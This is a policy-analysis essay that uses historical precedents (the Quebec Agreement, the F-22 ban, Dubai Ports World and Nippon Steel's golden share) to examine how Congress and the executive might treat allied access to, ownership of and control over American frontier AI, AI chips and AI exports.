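From 1943 to 1948, the United States needed Britain's consent to use the atomic bomb against another country. This is the closest precedent for the binding say over AI that some writers propose giving allies, and the reaction in Congress shows how senators might treat a similar arrangement.

### The Quebec Agreement

British scientists led atomic bomb research at first. In 1941 Britain's MAUD Committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible and sent its findings to Washington, where they sped up the American effort. Roosevelt proposed a joint project that autumn, but Churchill's government was confident of its lead and slow to reply. By the end of 1942 the Americans had overtaken the British and were withholding information from them.

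Churchill spent months trying to restore cooperation. On 19 August 1943 he and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement, which had four main promises:

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give information about it to a third country without the other's consent.
- The president would decide what commercial benefits Britain could draw from the work after the war.

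A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian oversaw the arrangement, and around two dozen British scientists went to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Britain once exercised its right to approve or veto the bomb's use, on 4 July 1945, when its representatives on the committee consented to the bombing of Japan. The United States had the bombs and the aircraft, so the British veto depended on the president keeping his word.

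In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue their countries' atomic collaboration after Japan's defeat. Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials could not find their copy of the agreement because someone had filed it with naval papers.

### Congress ends the sharing

Roosevelt had made these promises on his own authority, and the senators who drafted the post-war law on atomic energy did not know about them. Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill mainly to put civilians in charge of the technology. Early in 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had worked in Canada on the wartime project. The senators then tightened the bill and changed the title of its section on information from "dissemination" to "control".

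Truman signed the McMahon Act on 1 August 1946, which stopped the exchange of atomic information with all foreign countries, including Britain. Churchill later said McMahon had told him that there would have been no such act if senators had seen the Quebec Agreement. McMahon had reason to flatter a visiting prime minister, but the drafters did not know about the agreement, so they are unlikely to have meant to break it.

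On 12 May 1947, members of Congress learned that Britain had a veto over American use of the atomic bomb, when Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, told the congressional committee on atomic energy in a closed session. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, the Michigan Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, called the arrangement "astounding". Bourke Hickenlooper, an Iowa Republican who chaired the atomic committee, wanted Britain to give up the veto before it got any more American aid.

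Britain was badly short of dollars, and the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe, needed votes in Congress. The Americans also wanted uranium because their bomb plants were running short. A wartime arrangement entitled Britain to half the ore from the Belgian Congo, which it could not yet use.

On 7 January 1948 Britain gave up its veto over American use of the atomic bomb and let the United States take all the Congo's uranium ore for two years. In return it got information in nine areas, none of which covered weapons design, and Washington dropped the clause on commercial benefits. The two governments recorded the deal as parallel statements of intent, partly so that the administration would not have to submit it to Congress. The British public did not learn of the veto until 1954, when Churchill read the Quebec Agreement to the House of Commons.

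The veto ended partly because Britain needed money that only Congress could grant and held ore that Washington wanted. Secrecy added to the opposition, because senators learned of the promise only after they had legislated against it. A president who publicly gave an ally a veto over AI would avoid surprising Congress in this way, but would face the opposition before the agreement took effect.

### What restored cooperation

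American and British officials came close to a new arrangement in 1949. Then in February 1950 British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist from the British team at Los Alamos who had passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, and the talks collapsed. Britain continued alone and tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952. Congress loosened the law slightly in 1954 to let allies learn enough about American weapons to plan for their use.

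The larger change came after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite on 4 October 1957. Three weeks later President Eisenhower promised Prime Minister Harold Macmillan that he would ask Congress to amend the law. Britain did not test a true hydrogen bomb until 8 November, two weeks after the promise, although its hydrogen bomb is often credited with winning back American cooperation. It had announced successful tests in May, but those devices had fallen short of their intended power.

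Congress gave more weight than Eisenhower did to Britain's progress on atomic weapons. In 1958 it amended the Atomic Energy Act to let the president share weapons design only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, and only Britain qualified. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and it took effect a month later, after Congress had a chance to block it. It is still in force, and in 2024 the two countries removed its expiry date.

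Being able to build a bomb was not enough, since France tested one in 1960 and got no comparable agreement. Britain had also worked with the Americans during the war, and an American president lobbied for it. But the condition Congress chose suggests its members were reassured that sharing gave little away, because Britain already knew most of it. No ally today knows most of what the United States knows about frontier AI, and Britain's best-known AI laboratory, DeepMind, belongs to Google.

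Britain never recovered its veto over the American arsenal, but it did get narrower rights over weapons on its own soil. In January 1952 Truman and Churchill announced that any emergency use of American bases in Britain would be "a matter for joint decision". When the United States stationed Thor nuclear missiles in Britain from 1958, a launch needed both a British and an American officer, each with a key. A rule requiring an ally's consent before anyone uses an American military AI system from its territory would follow these later precedents rather than the Quebec Agreement.

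### A fighter, satellites and ports

In 1997 Congress barred the government from spending money to approve sales of the F-22 stealth fighter to any foreign country. David Obey, a Wisconsin Democrat, proposed the ban, chiefly to stop the aircraft's secret technology from spreading, and Congress renewed it year after year. Japan wanted the F-22 to replace ageing fighters, and Australia's new government asked about it in 2008, but neither could buy it. Production ended a few years later, so repealing the ban now would have no practical effect.

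The F-22 is the clearest case of Congress denying trusted allies an American technology outright. Congress did not oppose all stealth fighter sales to allies, however. The same allies bought the F-35, which the Pentagon designed from the start for export, and Australia and other allies shared the cost of developing it. Allies may therefore have a better chance of getting a technology when the project's budget includes foreign use from the first year.

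Congress has also hurt allies with measures aimed at China. In 1998, after reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, it moved commercial communications satellites onto the munitions list. American satellite parts then needed the same kind of licence as missile parts, even when the buyer was French. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman who voted for the change, says foreign manufacturers responded by selling "ITAR-free" satellites with no American components. He uses the episode to argue against new limits on chip exports, so he has a reason to stress the damage. But Congress later accepted much of the complaint, and in 2012 it let the president move the satellites back to lighter controls while keeping the bar on China.

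In 2006 members of Congress from both parties opposed letting a company owned by the government of Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates, run terminals at six American ports. The company, Dubai Ports World, had bought P&O, the British firm that ran them, and CFIUS cleared the purchase in January. Opponents argued that Arab state ownership might weaken security against terrorism, although the US Navy regularly used Dubai's own port. President Bush threatened to veto any bill that stopped the sale. On 8 March the House Appropriations Committee voted 62–2 to block it, and the next day the company said it would give up the American terminals.

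The United Arab Emirates is a partner, not an ally, and few in Congress had minded when a British company ran the same docks. But CFIUS's approval and President Bush's defense of the deal did not protect the Emirati buyer once the sale became a public issue. The committee attached its measure to a bill funding the Iraq war, which would have been hard for Bush to veto.

### The GAIN AI Act

Congress used the same method with AI chips in 2025. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act. They put it in the annual defence bill because Congress passes that bill every year.

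The central idea was a certificate. A company that wanted a licence to sell advanced AI chips to certain countries would have to certify that Americans had been offered them first. The version in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) set out the steps:

1. The seller publishes a notice of the chips it means to sell, with the price and quantity.
2. American buyers have at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of them on the same terms.
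3. The seller gives preference to any American who asks.
4. The seller certifies that it has no backlog of American orders, that the sale will not create one, and that foreign buyers are not getting a better price.

Without the certificate, the Commerce Department would have to refuse the licence. If Nvidia planned to sell 10,000 chips to a Chinese internet company and an American university asked for 2,000, the university would get those first. Nvidia could then apply to export the rest only if no other American order was waiting.

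### Were allies exempt?

Senator Jim Banks told National Review that his AI chip bill "will not restrict chip exports to our allies," in a statement that his office republished in *Jim Banks' AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025). But Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) reported that the bill would put American buyers ahead of those everywhere else, including Britain and the rest of Europe, and would ban exports of the most powerful chips to all destinations.

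The text supports Banks on the certificate. Sellers needed one for sales to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo and to "countries of concern", but not for sales to Japan or Germany.

The contrary reading had some basis. The amendment required a licence for every export of an advanced chip, except to countries on three lists in the export regulations. The lists cover most of NATO as well as Japan, South Korea and Australia, but not the Philippines or Thailand, which are also treaty allies. The amendment also included a statement of policy in favour of denying licences for the most powerful chips, without naming any countries. Such a statement has no legal force, but an official could have cited it when refusing a licence for exports to the Philippines.

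Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced a separate, narrower bill in November 2025, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025).

| | September 2025 amendment | November 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to a Japanese company | No licence needed under the act | No licence needed under the act |
| Sale to a Philippine company | Licence needed, but no certificate | No licence needed under the act |
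| Sale to a Chinese company | Licence and certificate | Licence and certificate |
| Sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Ireland | No licence needed under the act | Licence and certificate |
| What makes a country "of concern" | It hosts, or intends to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country | It is on existing lists for arms embargoes and terrorism, or is Hong Kong or Macau |

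The September definition could have covered the United Arab Emirates, an American partner. American officials had worried for years that China was building a military site at a port there, and the director of national intelligence would have decided whether the definition applied. The November definition removed that discretion. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* counts about two dozen countries under it.

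The Senate passed a third wording. Baker Botts' *“America First” for AI Chips* says this wording added a condition that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside their home market, and does not mention any limit by country. But Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* describes a version with the same condition and says that the certificate applied to countries of concern. Its writer opposed the bill and had no motive to make it sound mild. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the bill, said the same about the certificate in a letter to Senate leaders.

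Allies would have gained nothing directly, because only American orders would have counted as a backlog. Nvidia could have served a Chinese customer before a Japanese one as long as no American customer was waiting.

### Passage and removal

The Senate passed its defence bill by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October 2025. The GAIN AI Act was part of a package of amendments that leaders considered uncontroversial, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, so the tally does not show how many senators supported the act itself. House leaders had refused a floor vote on a similar proposal from John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat.

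The main opposition came from the White House and Nvidia. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, urged Republican senators to drop the measure, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). He wanted American companies to sell more widely, especially to allies, before the Chinese chip and telecommunications company Huawei took the market. Sacks, the most prominent official defending allied buyers, was therefore also defending sales to China. Microsoft backed the act, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*, and the chip industry's trade association opposed it.

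Negotiators from the two chambers left the act out of the final defence bill. The Senate passed that version on 17 December by 77 to 20 (The Washington Times, 2025), the same vote count as for the earlier version that included the act.

### From GAIN to AI OVERWATCH

Part of GAIN's idea survived in a January 2026 Commerce Department rule that let officials approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Banks's office says in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the rule adopted GAIN's core principles. That description is generous, because Banks had wanted to make sales to China harder, and the rule made priority for American buyers a condition for allowing them.

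Banks's next bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would write the policy into law. In July 2026 he got it into the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Before licensing less advanced chips for those countries, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply or take up capacity at chip factories abroad. Banks's summary lists no restrictions on sales to allies.

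By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Tim Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve its inclusion in the final defence package. Scott is the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Nvidia had lost influence since 2025, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent that day answering senators' questions about the company's compliance with export controls. Scott approved two other measures at the same time, both of which affect allies more than OVERWATCH does.

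The MATCH Act concerns allies as suppliers, and would further limit the chipmaking tools that ASML and its Japanese counterpart Tokyo Electron can sell to China. American officials would first negotiate with the allied governments, and the administration would then have to impose the controls on foreign companies itself. Eastland reports that ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue this year. An earlier draft banned foreign companies from servicing restricted machines in China. Negotiators softened the ban to a requirement for American permission, which would still apply to Dutch engineers working on Dutch machines.

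The Chip Security Act would affect allies because smugglers could divert chips from their countries to China. To prevent this, it would direct Commerce to require a way of tracking advanced AI chips sent abroad. Warren summarised this as "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". A hospital in Osaka could still buy the chips, but under American monitoring. OVERWATCH has a similar side effect, because it aims to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in overseas data centres, which a November 2026 Commerce rule had already begun to do.

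### The rest of the fiscal 2027 defence bill

Neither chamber's version of the FY2027 NDAA appears to promise allies access to frontier AI. Field (2026) compared the two versions in July in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. The AI sections she lists deal with the Pentagon's own use of the technology, such as procurement, incident reporting and human oversight of weapons. The Institute for Law & AI describes the drafts similarly, but also lists provisions on adversaries' AI. Negotiators could still add something on allies, but neither account mentions a proposal to do so.

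The bill is friendlier to allies on other subjects. The Senate Armed Services Committee lists these among its provisions:

- a new programme of defence technology cooperation with Israel
- talks with Germany on developing and producing missiles together
- a working group with Ukraine on drones, which Field says would also consider how to transfer technology
- a faster process for international agreements on science and technology
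- a briefing on using emerging technologies to help American and South Korean forces work together

The faster process could be the most useful to a joint AI project, since officials can spend years negotiating such agreements. It would shorten the paperwork but wouldn't settle what to share.

The committee would also stop the Pentagon from cutting its forces in Europe or South Korea until the defence secretary certifies that a cut is in the national interest. Its provision on Europe also protects the American hold on NATO's top military post. Senators who want to keep troops in Germany also want to keep an American in command of them, and they would probably want to keep similar control over an AI system shared with allies.

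The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warned in November that the bill's future was uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total spending and Iran. If it fails, the three chip measures will probably return under the Democrats, since Warren supports them all.

### Allies or China?

Congress's chip bills are aimed at China. The buyer-first certificate did not apply to sales to allies, and Christopher Coons, a sponsor of the November version, later signed the August 2026 letter defending allied access to American models. The MATCH Act is harsher on allied governments, and Dutch and Japanese companies would bear costs under it, but its purpose is also to keep chipmaking tools out of Chinese factories.

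The older cases are less reassuring. The McMahon Act and the F-22 ban were broad prohibitions that treated Britain and Japan like any other foreign country. Congress took 12 years to make an exception for Britain and never made one for Japan. In both cases, members mostly wanted to keep the technology secret, and they saw sharing it with an ally as another risk of a leak. The GAIN AI Act was better for allies because its drafters included an exemption from the start.

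In these cases, Congress has plainly resisted giving an ally rights over American technology, rather than access to it, only once. In 1947, senators objected to Britain's veto over American use of the atomic bomb. They were not hostile to Britain. Vandenberg, one of the objectors, helped pass the Marshall Plan, which funded Britain's recovery, a few months after Britain gave up the veto.

The exemption for allied buyers may also be less secure than the current bills suggest. In September 2025 Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, defended the GAIN AI Act by saying that "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. cannot use". His group stressed that the act covered only countries of concern, but his argument applies equally to a chip sold to Japan. The November bill already included a mild version of this argument. It let American cloud companies that Commerce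 designated as trusted install chips in friendly countries without the usual licences, but only if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States.

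## What does Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel show about allied ownership?

In June 2025 Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, bought US Steel for about $14.9 billion including debt. Nippon Steel keeps the profits, but President Trump can veto some of US Steel's most important decisions. The deal is a better guide to what Washington will let an ally own than the $550 billion investment fund Japan promised Trump, because Japan gets no shares through the fund.

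### Eighteen months of opposition

Cleveland-Cliffs, an American rival, offered $35 a share in cash and stock for US Steel in August 2023. On 18 December Nippon Steel offered $55 in cash, 40% above the market price, according to Recycling Today. The boards of Nippon Steel and US Steel unanimously approved the sale.

The leaders of the United Steelworkers, the main union at US Steel, had backed Cleveland-Cliffs and fought the Japanese bid. Within a day of the announcement, three Republican senators, JD Vance, Josh Hawley and Marco Rubio, asked the Treasury to block the sale. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, also vowed to stop it. Biden, Harris and Trump all opposed it while running for president in 2024, S&P Global reported.

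CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign purchases, received the companies' notice in March 2024 but could not agree on whether to approve the deal. Press reports at the time named the US trade representative, Katherine Tai, as the main opponent, while officials at the Treasury, State and Defense departments saw little risk in a Japanese owner. The committee passed the decision to Biden on 23 December, and he prohibited the sale on 3 January 2025. Electoral politics had delayed the deal but cannot fully explain his decision, because the Democrats had already lost Pennsylvania and Biden was about to leave office.

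Trump became more open to a deal after he won the election, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Nippon Steel kept adding commitments. In April he ordered a new CFIUS review. His order of 13 June, the White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel Corporation*, repeated Biden's finding of "credible evidence" that the buyer might act in ways that threatened national security. Both presidents therefore treated a company from a close ally as a possible threat, but they disagreed about whether a contract could contain it. CFIUS had sent Trump each agency's position, which the order does not disclose.

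Trump was the first president to reopen a CFIUS case that a predecessor had closed, according to the lawyers Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025) in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*. He relied on a standard clause in Biden's order that let the president issue further orders. Trump kept a similar clause in his own order, so a later president could reopen his approval of the purchase.

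### The terms

The companies closed the deal on 18 June 2025. They did not publish their security agreement with the government, but they listed its main commitments in Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel's *Nippon Steel Corporation and U. S. Steel Finalize Historic Partnership* (2025):

- Nippon Steel will invest about $11 billion in US Steel by 2028, including the first spending on a new plant that it will finish later.
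- US Steel will remain an American corporation with its headquarters in Pittsburgh.
- US citizens will hold a majority of the board seats.
- The chief executive and other key managers will be US citizens.
- US Steel will keep enough capacity at its American plants to meet demand in the United States.
- Nippon Steel will not interfere if US Steel seeks trade action under American law.

The last promise means that US Steel may ask Washington for tariffs on steel from Japan, its owner's home country.

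US Steel also issued the government a golden share, a special share that gives a government a veto over certain company decisions. With it, the government can appoint one independent director. The company needs the consent of the president or his designee to:

- reduce the promised investment
- change its name or move its headquarters
- move its legal home out of the United States
- transfer production or jobs abroad
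- make a material purchase of a competing American business
- take certain decisions on closing or idling American plants, on trade, on labour and on buying supplies abroad.

According to *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025), the golden share pays no dividend and carries no other vote, and three independent directors sit on a Government Security Committee that reports to both the board and the government.

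S&P Global reports that US Steel's charter bars it from closing, idling or selling its Granite City plant in Illinois before 18 June 2027, or any other plant before 18 June 2035, apart from temporary stoppages and disasters. The company also may not set its average spot price far below the market.

The charter requires consent from "Donald J. Trump" or his designee while he is president, and from the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. The White House told reporters that the power belonged to "whoever the president is", but Spotlight PA (2025) pointed out that the wording is specific to Trump.

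### How Washington has used the share

The first dispute came within three months of the purchase. In September 2025 US Steel told workers at Granite City, where it had shut down the last working blast furnace in 2023, that it would stop processing steel slabs. It promised to keep paying the roughly 800 workers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned the chief executive, David Burritt, that the administration would not allow the halt, according to AIST's *Trump Uses 'Golden Share' to Halt U.S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025).

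On 19 September the company reversed its decision. The White House said it had blocked the move "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority" (AP News, *The White House says it blocked US Steel's decision to stop processing*, 2025). US Steel would not discuss that claim. In December, US Steel announced that it would restart a blast furnace at Granite City, citing customer demand.

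In November, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025) named William Kimmitt, a Commerce under secretary, to exercise the veto for Trump and put David Shapiro, another Commerce official, on the board. The following June, a reporter asked Lutnick whether the government had used its golden share. "A little bit," he replied, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*, although he indicated that it had not needed to and described the approach as "noses in, fingers out".

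Nobody has reported a formal veto, but the threat over Granite City was enough to make US Steel keep work at the plant against its commercial judgement. Burritt has good reason to call Lutnick before planning another cut. The charter's protection for the plant expires next June.

The share has also drawn the government into labour relations. The security agreement complicated the union's contract talks with both US Steel and Cleveland-Cliffs, according to *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026), a Bloomberg Law article reposted by Portside. Noah (2026) argued in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections* that the share put Trump in a bind, because a president who can stop a plant from closing will get some of the blame if it closes.

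### The investment by late 2026

Nippon Steel appears to be keeping its promise to invest, though much of the money is still to come. US Steel's board approved $350 million to reline a blast furnace in Gary, Indiana, in December 2025. In April 2026 the company announced a $1.9 billion iron plant at its Big River site in Arkansas, according to SMM's *Behind the USD 15 Billion Iowa Mill*.

The largest project is a new rolling mill at the Edgar Thomson plant near Pittsburgh. US Steel put its cost at $2.5 billion in June, and Nikkei reported about $3 billion in October, according to CNA's *Nippon Steel to spend $3 billion in US Steel plant equipment upgrade*. In November, HeadTopics' *日本製鉄がUSスチール買収実現、ペンシルベニア工場で再生投資開始* described builders levelling the site and Japanese engineers using translation apps to teach their methods to the Americans. The mill should start operating in the second half of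 2029.

These three projects total about $5 billion, a little under half of the pledge. There are also smaller projects, but announcing an amount doesn't mean it has been spent.

The purchase has been profitable so far. In August Nippon Steel raised its earnings forecast, partly because of US Steel's results. American tariffs help Nippon Steel by keeping US steel prices high. SMM put the September price of a common type of steel at $1,285 a tonne in the United States and $845 in western Europe. A president could lower the tariff, which also applies to steel from Japan.

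Some of the opposition has faded. Fetterman now calls the deal "great news for our community", according to RealClearPennsylvania's opinion article *The Arsenal of Democracy Is Only as Strong as Its Steel* (2026). Nippon Steel and the union ended their lawsuits in September 2025, but within weeks the union accused US Steel of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments at Granite City.

### What an AI version might look like

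Nippon Steel got ownership and profits, and the US government kept control of the decisions it cared about most. The Japanese government got nothing directly, because the buyer was a private company.

American officials could apply the same method to an allied company that wanted to buy an AI laboratory. They would accept foreign money and let the profits go abroad, but they would want Americans to run the laboratory and want a veto over moving its technology. The right-hand column below is inference, because no such deal exists.

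| Term in the steel deal | Likely counterpart at an AI laboratory |
|---|---|
| US citizens run the company | Only US citizens handle the model's weights, the files that make up a trained model |
| No production or jobs move abroad without consent | No weights or training runs move abroad without consent |
| No closing of protected plants | No withdrawal of models that federal agencies rely on |
| $11 billion of investment in the United States | Data centres on American soil |
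| The owner cannot obstruct American trade action | The owner cannot obstruct American export controls |

On these terms, an ally would gain income but no secure access to the models. Lutnick's June 2026 ban on foreign use of Anthropic's newest models made no exception for shareholders. A similar ban might prevent a Japanese owner of an American laboratory from using that laboratory's models.

### Minority stakes have met less resistance

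Foreign investors already own parts of the leading AI companies. SoftBank held about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, after investing more than $30 billion. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Qatar's sovereign fund, Singapore's GIC and a Canadian teachers' pension fund have also invested in Anthropic. None of these purchases caused a fight like the one over US Steel, even though Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are partners rather than allies.

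Saudi investors have sometimes been kept out of American AI companies. In 2023, according to press reports, the Biden administration made a fund backed by Saudi Arabia's state oil company sell its shares in Rain AI, a small American chip designer. In 2024, when the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX was selling its stake in Anthropic, Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on security grounds. The largest block went to an Abu Dhabi fund instead. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a leaked memo that the company would seek Gulf money, though he was uneasy that it might enrich dictators.

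The size and type of the stake explain much of the difference. A fund with a few per cent of a company and no board seat cannot close a plant or order engineers to hand over a model. By contrast, Dubai Ports World, which Congress forced out in 2006, would have run American port terminals.

Trump put a similar distinction into the America First Investment Policy, a memorandum signed on 21 February 2025. It welcomes passive investment from all foreigners, meaning stakes that bring no votes, no board seat and no access to unpublished technology. It also promises a faster review of advanced technology purchases by investors from allies and partners who want more than a passive stake, provided they keep their distance from China and other adversaries.

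The policy also tells CFIUS to stop using what Friedman and colleagues call "overly bureaucratic, complex and open-ended" agreements to manage security risks. They see the golden share as being in tension with the policy. The tension is clear, because four months after promising allies a simpler process, Trump approved Nippon Steel's purchase on condition that the government got a veto with no expiry date.

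Lawyers disagree about how far the government's golden share in US Steel departs from past practice. Cooley and colleagues warn that CFIUS could now demand one in other deals and "effectively nationalize" American businesses. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official, told S&P Global that the government often asks for similar promises, including a director it approves. He thought investors should worry more about whether CFIUS would start demanding large spending commitments. Reuben Miller, an analyst at Mergermarket, supported Trump's approval of the deal but told clients that the share might discourage foreign investment in the long term, according to the Herald-Star (2025).

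### How far does the steel case apply to AI?

US Steel had political defenders that AI laboratories lack. The United Steelworkers has its headquarters in Pittsburgh, in a state that both parties needed to win in 2024. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that presidential politics there delayed the deal for more than a year after shareholders had approved it. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, in a safely Democratic state. Their engineers have no comparable union, and no mill town depends on either company.

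The security argument, however, would be much stronger for AI than it was for steel. The Pentagon estimated in 2018 that the armed forces needed only about 3% of American steel output, and Biden worried mainly about supply in a crisis. Frontier models can find security holes in banks and power grids, and an employee could copy a model's weights abroad, which is impossible with a blast furnace. Trump changed his mind about steel soon after an election, but opposition based on fear of a leak would continue after the vote. It would come from intelligence officials and China hawks in both parties, and promises about jobs would do little to satisfy them.

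The steel and AI cases also differ in who has the better technology. Nippon Steel offered US Steel money and more advanced methods, so Washington had good reason to want Japanese engineers in Pennsylvania. An ally buying into an American AI laboratory would usually want to learn from it instead. Companies that make something the laboratories need, such as the Korean makers of AI memory chips, are exceptions and would have more bargaining power.

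A full takeover of OpenAI or Anthropic is unlikely for simpler reasons. SoftBank paid more than twice the price of US Steel for about a tenth of OpenAI. Buying more shares might not bring control, because a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and a trust whose members hold no shares in Anthropic can choose most of its directors. A more realistic goal for allies is a larger minority stake with a board seat. CFIUS can review such a purchase and could demand terms like those in the table.

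An allied government might also seek its own golden share. Britain has one in the defence company BAE Systems. An American AI laboratory could issue one to the British government, with a veto over, for example, how its models run in British hospitals. The company could do this by changing its charter, without a treaty or an act of Congress. But CFIUS could treat a foreign government's veto as control, and the president could block the share. No American company or allied government appears to have proposed such a share.

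## Does exporting American AI replace sharing control of it?

The Trump administration's main offer to allies is to sell them AI. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which told the Commerce Department to promote exports of American chips, cloud services, models and applications as a package. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), Trump said he wanted to strengthen relationships with allies and secure America's "technological dominance". If allies are content as customers, Washington may never have to consider sharing control with them.

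### What a package contains

Commerce took proposals from groups of companies, or consortia, between 1 April and 30 June 2026. Under its rules, in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), each consortium had to offer five layers:

1. chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking
2. tools for preparing and labelling data
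3. AI models
4. security for the models
5. applications for a particular use, such as healthcare or farming

A health ministry could therefore buy software that reads scans, the model behind it and the data centre that runs both.

An American company must lead each consortium, and Americans must normally own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the model. At least 51% of the hardware's value should also come from the United States, although Commerce can accept less and may have to, since TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips in Taiwan.

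Foreign companies can join a consortium, but they may provide the models or the largest share of the hardware only in exceptional cases, when the commerce secretary decides this serves American interests. Commerce calls such a company a "National Champion Enterprise" and allows it that role only in sales to its own country. A consortium selling to France could perhaps use models from the French company Mistral, but it could not sell the same package to Germany.

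Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November, Commerce chose 33 consortia under the programme's new name, the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for super intelligence). Nineteen companies lead them, some more than one, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Salesforce, one of the 19, offers AI agents that run in its cloud on its own and other companies' models, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). American commercial diplomats will present the packages to foreign buyers as a "menu".

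### Money and deals

Trump ordered federal agencies to support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees, insurance and share purchases, but created no new fund. *Promoting the Stack*, a guide to the order by the think tank IAPS, names three agencies that would help finance deals. The Export-Import Bank lends to foreign customers who buy American goods. The International Development Finance Corporation can lend to projects abroad, insure them or buy shares in them. The Trade and Development Agency pays for feasibility studies.

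Most of this help is credit, so the buyer still pays. If an American agency bought shares, it would own part of a data centre in the buyer's country without giving the buyer a stake in anything in the United States.

No purchase from the menu appears to have been reported by early December 2026, less than three weeks after Commerce published it. A selected consortium gets government support but must still find a customer. Commerce planned to open a second route on 30 November for companies that already have a particular deal in mind. These companies need to supply only the layers that the deal requires.

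The best-known deals were made in the Gulf, outside the AI Exports Program. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia joined its first phase. That November the Commerce Department cleared the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy tens of thousands of Nvidia's advanced chips. Both countries are partners rather than allies. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the government could end up approving deals that companies would pursue anyway.

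### The argument from market share

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser when the programme began, judged export rules by asking "does this help the American tech stack dominate the world?", according to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*.

The reasoning is that a supplier shapes how its customers work. A hospital that trains its staff on Microsoft's cloud and writes software for Nvidia's chips would find it expensive to switch, so American technical standards become the local ones. Exports also pay for research. Thomas Howell, the trade lawyer who wrote the CSIS article, argues that tighter export limits would reduce chipmakers' foreign revenue and capital and slow their innovation.

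The last part of the case concerns China. Sacks feared that developing countries would run on chips from Huawei and models from DeepSeek, both Chinese companies. Trump warned in July 2025 that the greatest threat was to "forfeit the race and force our partners into a rival technology". William Kimmitt, the Commerce under secretary who holds Trump's veto at US Steel, said in March 2026 that American leadership depends on exporting AI to allies (Department of Commerce, 2026).

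On this reasoning, the United States gains influence from the sale itself and does not need to offer the buyer a vote. But Washington cannot use that influence freely, because threatening to stop supplying a country gives that country and others a reason to buy elsewhere.

The argument about China is also weaker for the closest allies. Australia and Japan kept Huawei out of their 5G networks, so they are unlikely to run public services on its AI chips. Europe is more contested. Huawei has expanded there and in Latin America, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*. Chinese models are harder to keep out than Chinese chips because anyone can download some of the strongest ones.

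Commerce's selection criteria follow Sacks's logic. A consortium has a stronger case if American officials could sway a buyer who is choosing between American and Chinese technology. An ally that has already ruled out China may therefore get less attention than a government still considering offers from both countries.

### What a buyer gets and lacks

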